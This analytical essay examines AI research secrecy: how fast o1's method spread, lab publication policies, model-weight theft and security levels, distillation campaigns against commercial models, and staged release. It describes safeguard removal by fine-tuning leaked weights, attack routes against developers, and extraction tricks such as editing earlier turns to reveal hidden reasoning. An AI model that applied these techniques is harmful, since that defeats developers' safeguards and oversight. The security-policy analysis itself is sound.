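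Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the company Zeki Data of researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over twelve months. The analysis found that 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the development of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Zeki did not measure how much confidential information moved with these people. A contract can forbid engineers to take code with them, but they still remember which experiments failed, and that knowledge alone could save a new employer months of work.

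A rival may also find the same idea independently, and the more rivals there are, the sooner one of them will. Suppose five companies are looking for a method, and each would take three years on average to find it, with luck deciding when. On average, the first will find it after about seven months. This estimate assumes that the companies search independently. If they all share a mistaken belief, the secret could last much longer.

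Finally, a rival can learn a lot just from the news that a method works. Research is risky because most ideas fail, and a competitor's success removes much of that risk. A company that would never have committed a tenth of its chips to an unproven method may do so the week after someone else demonstrates it.

### How long OpenAI's reasoning method stayed secret

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is a good case for measuring how long a secret lasts, because the important dates are public.

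| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | OpenAI gets its first convincing results internally |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and withholds the recipe |
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek previews a reasoning model, 69 days later |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 and publishes its method |

OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how to train such a model, but it did say that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Rivals now knew roughly what to build, and they could see from OpenAI's graphs that more compute would make it better.

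Attempts to reproduce OpenAI's o1 began immediately after its release. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), from October, describes one made from limited information. *o1-Coder* (2024), from December, lists fifteen replication projects and rival reasoning models. Not all of them succeeded, but DeepSeek (2024) had already reported matching o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks. A forum post from the day of DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, judged the model weaker than o1-preview on other tasks.

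The recipe that DeepSeek published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is surprisingly simple. DeepSeek took an existing language model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions, and each solution earned a reward r, mostly for a correct final answer. The training algorithm then scored each solution against the other 15:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

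If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, and a correct one earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A correct solution gets an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like the correct ones and less likely to write ones like the others.

During training, an experimental version of DeepSeek's R1 began to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches without being shown how to reason. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. OpenAI had reported 74.4 percent for o1 and 44.6 percent for o1-preview. DeepSeek added further stages of training to produce R1, partly because the experimental version's output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read.

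OpenAI's method stayed secret for about ten weeks after the announcement of o1-preview if the test is when another model matched it at mathematics, or four months if the test is when a comparable model came out with a published method. OpenAI had already withheld its results for more than a year before the announcement. Pachocki recalls that when the results arrived in 2023, he and a colleague spent the night at the office thinking about how to alert people to what the results meant. The fact that such a method worked may have been a more valuable secret than the method itself, and OpenAI revealed that fact by selling the product.

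The dates don't prove that the announcement caused DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek's training algorithm had appeared in a paper in 2024, so the company may already have been working on a similar approach. DeepSeek says that R1's success didn't depend on training on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. If some of those outputs did help, the 69 days partly reflect copying. The example is also subject to selection bias. o1 is a famous case because others reproduced it, and outsiders may never hear of a method that nobody has reproduced.

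Still, ten weeks is longer than the six weeks by which Anthropic has delayed its next training run, so keeping a secret like this could give a careful developer enough time for one such delay, but probably not two.

### Which kinds of openness Bostrom favors

Bostrom judges openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get whoever controls a powerful AI to use it for the common good. His verdict depends on the kind of information.

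He is most doubtful about sharing scientific findings and source code when advanced AI is close. If every developer has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate them, and more of them will be near the front. If a safety mechanism needs six months of extra work that can't begin until the AI is otherwise finished, the leader in a tight race can't do that work without losing its place. It also can't accept a safe design that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a large enough field, at least one team will probably go ahead without the safeguards.

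Bostrom is much less worried about early publication. Whatever researchers publish long before advanced AI arrives will have spread by the final stage anyway, so a project could start open and close later. This was Sutskever's plan for OpenAI. But openness that a developer can withdraw at any time isn't a believable promise to share the benefits, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness.

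Sharing safety techniques seems "unambiguously good" to him, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also wants outsiders to help because they may correct a bias among developers. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what an AI can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety.

He also generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and how it makes decisions. Rivals that expect to share in a project's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. He is torn about openness on capabilities and expected progress, because disclosure helps society prepare but may intensify the race. It could also show a government exactly when to take over a leading project.

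Open science makes it less likely that one company monopolizes advanced AI, but it doesn't necessarily spread power widely. If chips become the deciding factor, influence goes to those who already have money and political power. If chips are already plentiful and only one last idea is missing, openness may help a small group that adds the idea to everyone else's published work. Today's shortage of chips makes it look more likely that influence will go to those who are already rich and powerful.

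Whether to publish also depends on whose lives count. Nearly 1 percent of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI would prevent most deaths, getting it a year earlier could save up to about 1 percent of the people now alive. Someone who cares only about them might accept up to about one percentage point of extra risk that everyone dies to get it a year earlier, but someone who gives future generations equal weight would refuse, because extinction would also prevent all the lives that could follow. Bostrom expects that a little more openness would change the speed of progress only modestly, so its effect on how close the race is matters more to people who give future generations equal weight.

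His argument for secrecy near the end depends on the leader using its lead for safety. If a company keeps its methods secret and then uses the extra months to build a larger model, society loses the benefits of open science without getting any extra caution.

### From open papers to embargoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, adopted one of the strictest publication policies in the field. On November 22, 2018, it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default" (MIRI, 2018). It would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

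MIRI adopted the new policy partly because it feared helping others build dangerous AI, but it also wanted to spend less time explaining half-formed ideas. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided whole lines of thought because they worried about where those might lead if published. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share.

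MIRI expected that withholding results would make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism, work with outsiders and persuade donors that its work deserved support. It also admitted that the longer it waited to release a result, the more likely others were to waste time rediscovering it.

Some people on AI safety forums have proposed a larger version, in which safety-minded researchers share their discoveries only with each other but can still read everything that others publish. If the group produces a tenth of all useful ideas and everyone else publishes, it has 100 ideas for every 90 that its rivals have, an advantage of about 11 percent. That would help, but it's tiny compared with a rival's threefold advantage in chips, and it shrinks if the rivals stop publishing too. The group might gain more if it found one exceptional idea, which could be worth far more than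 the average. It would also have to decide whom to trust with each discovery, which could slow its own members more than it slows a large company with good internal communication.

Large companies began withholding research later, and more for commercial reasons, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the company had made its internal review of papers tougher and was holding back some strategically sensitive work on generative AI for six months before publication (The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

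Google had good reason to regret publishing the transformer, which OpenAI then used to build GPT. One DeepMind researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now" (Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

A six-month embargo would have outlasted the four months DeepSeek needed after o1's release. But an embargo works only if the company avoids revealing the result through a product and keeps improving its methods while it waits. In the one-year example, a rival that got the careful developer's current method after six months would still jump to 24 units of effective compute, while the careful developer would have about 7 unless it had found a better method by then.

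The new rules may have made it harder for DeepMind to hire and keep researchers. Nolan reports that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter rules, and researchers like to publish because papers build their reputations. But Anthropic hired 22 for each departure in 2025, and it doesn't publish its training recipes either. DeepMind staff also mentioned pay, low morale and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. Secrecy probably hurts hiring and retention more at a laboratory that people joined in order to publish.

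In 2026 the leading American companies publish much more about safety and their models' capabilities than about how they train them. OpenAI has a separate blog for early alignment research. Its opening post, *Hello World*, promises work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published", including ideas too narrow or unfinished for a paper. In September the company also described how much of its own research AI agents had taken over. Fortune reported that several internal teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handled much of that work. Competitors can use this information to gauge OpenAI's progress, but not to build the agents themselves.

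### Safety research that also raises capability

Bostrom's advice to share safety techniques and be careful with other science works only if a developer can tell which is which. MIRI explained the difficulty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower limit instead of a single number, which shows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more reliable but not faster, and a safety discovery of that kind would be harmless to publish. Probability theory doesn't classify photographs by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that do. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its own results would resemble.

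MIRI added that publishing a new theory is less dangerous if advanced AI is near, because the theory would have little time to influence how people build it. If Pachocki is right that recursive self-improvement is a few years away, MIRI's reasoning now supports publishing more of this kind of theory than it did in 2018.

Research on current models is harder to separate into safety and capability work. OpenAI reported that o1-preview gave safe answers to 93 percent of a set of difficult prompts, many designed to trick it into breaking its rules, compared with 71 percent for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI credited the improvement partly to the model's ability to reason about the rules. The training method therefore improved safety as well as greatly increasing capability, so Bostrom's advice supports both publishing and withholding it.

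The size of a developer's lead gives some guidance on when to publish. Suppose the careful developer has a safety technique that would also make the rival's training 10 percent more efficient. Publishing it today would raise the rival from 3 to 3.3 units and reduce the share of compute that the careful developer can give up for safety from 25 to about 18 percent. Publishing it six months later would cut that share from 13 to 5 percent, so if the developer is going to share the technique, it should do so early.

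A developer that publishes a safety technique benefits only if its rivals use it. A careless company will adopt a technique that also improves its product, as the whole industry did with training on human feedback, but it may ignore one that only makes the model safer. The techniques that rivals are most likely to adopt are therefore often the ones that give away the most competitive advantage. If a developer publishes only safety research that doesn't help rivals compete, careless rivals may not use it.

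When OpenAI announced o1, it published a rule against training a model's reasoning to look presentable. Rivals can follow this rule without learning anything about how to build a better reasoning model. DeepSeek didn't follow it when training R1. To train the model to avoid harmful answers, DeepSeek judged its reasoning as well as its final answers. It also rewarded reasoning that stuck to one language because people found it easier to read, even though this slightly lowered performance.

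Some safety research stays secret. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra benefits from "important advancements" in alignment that OpenAI had been working on for a long time, and that it is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. He doesn't describe the advances, possibly because they are hard to separate from the rest of the training recipe or because OpenAI wants to keep a product advantage. If the advances work as well as he suggests, other companies' models are less safe than they could be.

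### Results that nobody can check or credit

Outsiders know that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning only because DeepSeek published its method. They can therefore debate whether this was a mistake and test the model for its effects. When a company says its new model is better aligned but keeps the method secret, outsiders can still test the model's behavior, but they can't tell whether the training fixed the underlying problem or only taught the model to pass such tests. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, so a safety claim based on a secret method deserves more suspicion than a claimed speedup based on one.

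Hiding a model's reasoning also deprives users of information. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison objected that he could run a complex prompt on o1 and not see key details of how the model had handled it. He called this a big step backwards for a developer building on the model.

Secrecy also deprives researchers of credit. A scientist whose best work is secret can't show it to a future employer, and someone else who independently finds the same thing may publish first and get the credit. Researchers who care about their reputation then have a reason to move to a laboratory that lets them publish, and they take what they know with them. A ban on papers may therefore cause more ideas to leak through departing staff.

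A developer could keep its training methods private and still let others examine the evidence that its systems are safe. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a forum post, proposes that the public should know what the latest systems can do, and that scientists should be able to do alignment research on them and criticize the developer's argument that they are safe. The post notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Similarly, departing staff could take an AI company's methods to a rival while researchers who might have found a flaw in its safety work know nothing about that work.

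## Withholding model weights, and how capability is copied anyway

A rival that obtains a developer's model weights has a finished model at once, while one that learns only the developer's methods still has to train its own. Keeping the weights private stops rivals from getting the finished model only if nobody steals them, and rivals can still train their own models on the answers the developer's model gives to paying customers.

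### What the weights give, and to whom

Running a model costs very little compared with training it. In a study of protecting weights, RAND (2024) put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), which is less than $7 per million words. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

A person with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests because its training made refusals likely, and further training on examples of compliance can make refusals unlikely. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out in its review of open models that this fine-tuning needs far less compute than the original training. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to medicine as easily as to fraud. Someone with the weights can also distill the model into a smaller one that runs on cheaper machines.

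Someone who obtains the weights doesn't learn how to build the next model, because the training data, the code and the lessons of failed experiments stay with the developer. They also need chips to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter uses one byte, and an Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 H100s. A small company or a criminal gang could rent that many, but serving millions of customers would take far more.

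Suppose the careful developer in the one-year example loses its weights today. The table shows how long different recipients would otherwise have needed to train an equally capable model, assuming the rival's effective compute grows 4-fold a year and the other two recipients' grows 3-fold.

| Who gets the weights | Effective compute today | Time needed to match the model |
|---|---|---|
| Less careful rival | 3 | 2.5 months |
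| Small laboratory | 0.5 | 23 months |
| Criminal group | 0.01 | 5.5 years |

The rival saves two and a half months and the cost of one training run. It would gain much more from the careful developer's methods, which would put it a year ahead. The criminal group gains a model it would probably never have trained, since few such groups will triple their computing power every year for five years.

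A developer that mainly fears misuse should therefore guard its weights most closely, while one that fears a rival with more chips should worry more about its methods. This could change once AI systems do most of the research, because a rival that obtained the weights and had three times the developer's hardware could run three times as many copies of its best AI researcher and have them work on better methods.

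Publishing weights is also permanent. CSET notes that nobody can close or effectively contain a model after its release. A company that runs the model on its own servers can stop the misuse it detects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking, surveillance, fraud and other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. If the same people had used a downloaded model, its developer would probably not have known, and could not have cut them off. Someone may also find a way to bring out a dangerous ability that the developer's tests missed. A developer that is unsure about a model can therefore withhold the weights at first and publish them later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.

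### Theft and the five security levels

Withholding weights achieves little if someone can steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to attack a developer, from software flaws and bribery to an armed break-in. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Leading models have also leaked, with no way to get them back. RAND cites one leak from Meta and one from Mistral, though it treats only one as a clear case.

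RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and defines a security level to match each:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, records of access |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
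| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The higher levels also require independent layers of defense: two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If each layer stopped 90 percent of attempts, two layers would let through 1 attempt in 100 and four would let through 1 in 10,000. Real layers are seldom fully independent, since one bribed administrator may get past several. Attackers can also keep trying, and an operation with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

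Large models are harder to steal because there is more data to copy. If hardware limited outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need almost four months to copy a terabyte. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they would be very useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work. The experts also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, which would slow research at a large company.

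Strong security is therefore one of the safety measures that slow a developer down. A less careful rival can skip it, but its weights are then easier to steal. A thief who wants a powerful model and doesn't care whose it is will target the company with the weakest protection.

It is unclear which level the leading developers meet in 2026. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the five levels to training methods, suggests only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" practices close to the lower levels. Anthropic postponed a training run, partly to protect its weights better, which suggests that it doesn't consider its present security good enough for its next model. RAND said in 2024 that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

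The attackers may also have improved since 2024. If a criminal group can use a model as good at hacking as the ones that broke into Hugging Face, the group may belong in a higher class than its staff and budget suggest.

Methods are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An outsider can learn some of them from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND still thinks companies can substantially reduce the risk of leaks. But a careful developer that fears a rival with more chips has to rely on keeping its methods secret, even though they leak more easily than weights.

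### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The copier writes prompts that exercise the skill it wants, collects the teacher's answers, throws out the bad ones, and trains the student to make the rest more likely. For each answer, the training reduces

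loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + …)

where p₁ is the probability that the student gives to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ the probability it gives to the second, and so on. The loss falls to zero if the student would produce exactly that answer every time.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how, in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach appeals to developers short of chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it.

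Distillation works better with the teacher's weights. Suppose the teacher gives a 60 percent chance that the next word is "rises", 30 percent that it is "grows" and 10 percent that it is "climbs". An answer contains only one of these words, but someone with the weights can see all three probabilities and train the student to match them. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies that distill their own models can use this kind of internal information, while covert copiers often have only the outputs. Withholding weights therefore makes copying less efficient even when it can't prevent it.

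A copier can also use the teacher model to grade answers. DeepSeek's R1 learned mostly from problems whose answers a program could check, but no program can reliably grade an essay or a business plan. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and trained its own model on the grades. Because the student learns from grades on its own answers instead of imitating Claude's, it could in principle become better than Claude at some tasks. According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, OpenAI reported attempts to recreate its whole training pipeline. As a copier recreates more of the pipeline, distillation comes closer to leaking the training method itself.

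Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities. How much the student model learns depends on how many outputs the copier collects and how much compute the copier has for training. Anthropic says collecting outputs on a large scale also takes advanced chips.

Copying a model's abilities usually doesn't copy its safeguards. A copier that wants coding skill asks for code, so the student model is trained on few of the teacher's refusals. Anthropic concludes that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its protections. That is plausible, but the danger of a copy also depends partly on whether the copier adds protections of its own. DeepSeek did train R1 to avoid harmful answers.

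### The copying campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Later accusations involved larger numbers. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* covers a letter Anthropic wrote to two US senators in June. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives the September figures for Alibaba, and *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) gives those for Moonshot.

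| When Anthropic reported it | Company it blamed | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | More than 28.8 million (April 22 to June 5) |
| September | Moonshot | More than 23 million |
| September | Alibaba | More than 151 million (May to July) |

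The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures can't simply be added together. Some of the increase may also reflect better detection.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so copiers reach it through services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its copying with unrelated customers' requests. Just Security notes that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. A single account's traffic can look ordinary. The almost 25,000 accounts in the June letter averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. The pattern becomes clear only when Anthropic compares many accounts and finds thousands of variations on the same prompt.

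Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a reselling service that Anthropic believes MiniMax set up to collect customers' conversations for training. The service offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none from China. If Anthropic is right, the questions came from real users with real problems, and would be very hard to tell from normal use.

OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, and in September it said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA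 accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024.

The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and it argues that people see rapid Chinese progress as evidence against those controls only because they don't know about the copying. That may be correct, but it also lets Anthropic credit its own work for a competitor's success. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and design.

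It is also unclear whether the copying is illegal. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models. But neither country's law has a clear, usable definition of distillation, according to a Chinese intellectual property specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). The specialist thought this was why American companies had lobbied the government instead of suing. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

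*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had neither banned these models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. American companies did more on their own. Anthropic blocks requests that it confidently identifies as copying, shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, and can require suspicious accounts to prove their identity. It also stops new accounts that connect their own software to Claude from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which copiers do to make the model reveal its reasoning. Honest customers lose some freedom as well, because copiers' techniques also have innocent uses.

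These defenses seem to have had some effect. In November, The Business Times reported that they had slowed Chinese development, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described simultaneous pressure from the government and American rivals. The new chip rule took effect too late in November to explain most of the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 so far. Better defenses against copying and the ordinary problems of a large training run are more likely causes.

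### How much time withholding buys

Copying can begin on the day a model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax then had to collect enough of the model's answers and train its own model on them.

The 93-day lag of the best open-weight model is a rough estimate of how much time a developer gains by withholding its weights while selling access. The estimate is rough because open-weight developers also make their own discoveries, and because an open-weight model can match a benchmark score before it matches the underlying ability. If the new defenses work, the lag should grow.

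One company's defenses can't delay copiers for long if its competitors' models are easier to copy. After OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards, Moonshot reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases were strong enough to be attractive substitutes. Suppose the best model is impossible to copy but a model two months behind it is easy to copy. The leader's defenses then set back the model a copier can learn from by at most two months. They could delay copiers longer only if the other companies protected their models equally well.

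Copying can make a race more dangerous even if the copier never takes the lead. In the 2013 model, when enmity is at its maximum, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. If distillation shrinks that lead from 0.4 to 0.2, the risk of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent.

A developer that copies a stronger model may also come to depend on it. White House official Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as methods of detecting copying improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A company that loses access to the stronger model keeps everything its own model has already learned, but must find the next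 improvement itself.

A developer could avoid distillation by selling no access to its models, but it would lose the income that pays for its chips. A developer whose rival has more compute can't easily afford that loss.

### The case for open weights

Some of the strongest arguments for publishing weights are about safety. With a copy of a model, researchers can study its internal calculations, retrain it to see whether an unwanted behavior returns, and repeat another team's experiment on exactly the same system. A company that sells access can change the model halfway through a study or turn away a critic. Outside testers also wouldn't need to worry about displeasing the developer of a model they had downloaded.

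Open weights also help people defend themselves. A hospital or a bank can use an open model to look for flaws in its software without sending confidential data to another company. An engineer protecting a power grid in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude may have no other strong model to use. Open weights also let more people look for faults in the model itself and publish what they find without the developer's permission.

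Withholding weights can also concentrate power. CSET quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers the short-term dangers of proprietary AI "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from misuse of open models. He worries that proprietary systems will soon control most of the information people see. If only a few companies have strong models, they decide which questions the models answer, who may use them and at what price. Open models give dissatisfied customers an alternative. The researcher Andrew Ng argues that some large companies also exaggerate the dangers of AI to obtain licensing rules that would hold back open competitors.

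The analogy with open-source software is weaker than it looks. A programmer can read source code and spot a mistake, but a model's weights are a vast list of numbers that nobody can read in that way. When people find a fault in an open model, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants to exploit the fault will keep the old one.

Open weights also spread power less widely than their supporters hope, because many people lack the compute and data to do much with them, and users still depend on a few companies continuing to publish. Even so, the argument that open weights spread power is harder to answer than the argument that they help research. A closed developer could give independent researchers deep access to its models, but its customers will still depend on it as long as it alone can switch the model off.

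Open models can slow the race or speed it up. CSET lists lower revenue for developers as a risk, since customers who can download a good model may stop paying for a slightly better one. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome that, because the leaders would have less money for chips. But leaders might also rush out new models to stay ahead of the free ones. Which effect is stronger depends on how much customers will pay for a model that is a few months ahead.

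### What one developer's restraint achieves

A common test for these decisions is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

The second term is rarely zero, because people already have search engines, commercial models and older open models. Suppose criminals with a certain AI ability would cause $100 million of damage a month. If a developer publishes the first model with that ability three months before anyone else would have, it adds about $300 million of damage. Another developer that publishes an equivalent model a month later adds almost nothing.

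How much harm a developer prevents by withholding model weights depends on what other developers have released. When Amazon released the weights of its Ergo models in 2026, anyone looking for the most capable model to misuse could already download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so withholding Ergo would have prevented little harm. The same is probably true of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model whose weights the French company Mistral released in late October, according to The Next Web.

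It would have mattered more if Moonshot had withheld the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag would then have grown by up to 84 days, the gap between that model and Ergo, or by less if another open model falls between the two. If Anthropic, OpenAI or Google published the weights of its best model, most or all of the 93-day lag would disappear.

A model that is six months behind on average may be ahead in biology or hacking, so developers need to compare the specific abilities that could do harm rather than rely on overall scores. A new release can also reach new people without being more capable, if it is cheaper to run or comes from a country they trust. For example, American companies that avoid Chinese models might use Ergo, which would increase both its benefits and its risks.

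If Kimi already gives researchers and small companies a strong model, Ergo also adds less to research and competition than it would if Kimi didn't exist. Ergo's clearest extra benefit may be that users depend less on Moonshot, whose next model could be late or closed. Zhou reports that Washington's response to Chinese open models includes efforts to strengthen American ones. Strengthening American models makes sense as a way to reduce dependence on China, but it does nothing to reduce misuse.

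Applying the test one release at a time can also hide a gradual increase. If ten developers each publish a model that is 5 percent more useful to criminals than the last, each can say it added very little. But the tenth model is 63 percent more useful to criminals than the best open model was at the start. It would be better to compare each release with what criminals would have had if all the developers had followed the same rule, but one company can't make the others follow it.

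In a post for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal observes that smaller teams soon reproduce large organizations' results with far fewer resources. This could mean that a very large number of people might be able to build dangerous advanced AI before anyone can build a safe version. Even if the most careful developer won the race, its AI would then also have to protect people from all the unsafe systems that followed. She suggests investing in information security and secrecy to make such widespread access less likely.

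## Staged release: widening access step by step

A developer that doesn't want to withhold a model entirely can release it in stages and use the time between them to reduce risk. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists watching for malicious users and studying possible harms as examples. Unlike complete secrecy, staged release lets a company start earning money and helping people before it is sure the model is safe for everyone.

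### What a developer restricts, and who decides

A developer can restrict a model's size, its users or its functions. OpenAI released smaller versions of GPT-2 before the full model. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. OpenAI gave everyone access to GPT-6 Astra but blocked some kinds of hacking work.

At each stage, the developer watches for misuse, for ways around the safeguards, and for harmless requests that the safeguards block by mistake. Deciding beforehand which findings would stop the release helps, because a company that is eager to go ahead can call almost any result good enough. In August 2019, OpenAI said it expected to release the largest version of GPT-2 within a few months, but that its research partners' findings or malicious use of the version it had just released could change that plan. The announcement did not specify which findings,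 or how much malicious use, would change the plan.

The developer usually decides alone who gets access at each stage. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that testers could report unflattering results without fear of losing their access. When Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work, but it ran the program itself.

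Staged release is meant to help developers learn about misuse before it is widespread and to give defenders a head start, but these purposes call for different early users. A developer needs users who resemble the eventual public, including dishonest people, to learn how a model will be misused, yet it has to keep dishonest people out to give defenders a head start. A trial with fifty banks and software companies can therefore uncover many flaws in their software, but it reveals little about what criminals would try.

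Stages have no standard length. Serious research on a model's social effects can take weeks, months or years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, but a leak can end a stage much sooner. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers before it published the weights, but someone leaked the weights after 12 days.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a person gave it. OpenAI published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI first planned to withhold the full model, then switched in May to what it called a "staged release".

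| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model's size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.56 billion | 100% |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI spaced out its releases to allow time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Four universities and institutes studied the full model while it was still private.

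Researchers at Cornell tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news articles. In one group, 72 percent judged them credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the model's unselected output would probably have done worse.

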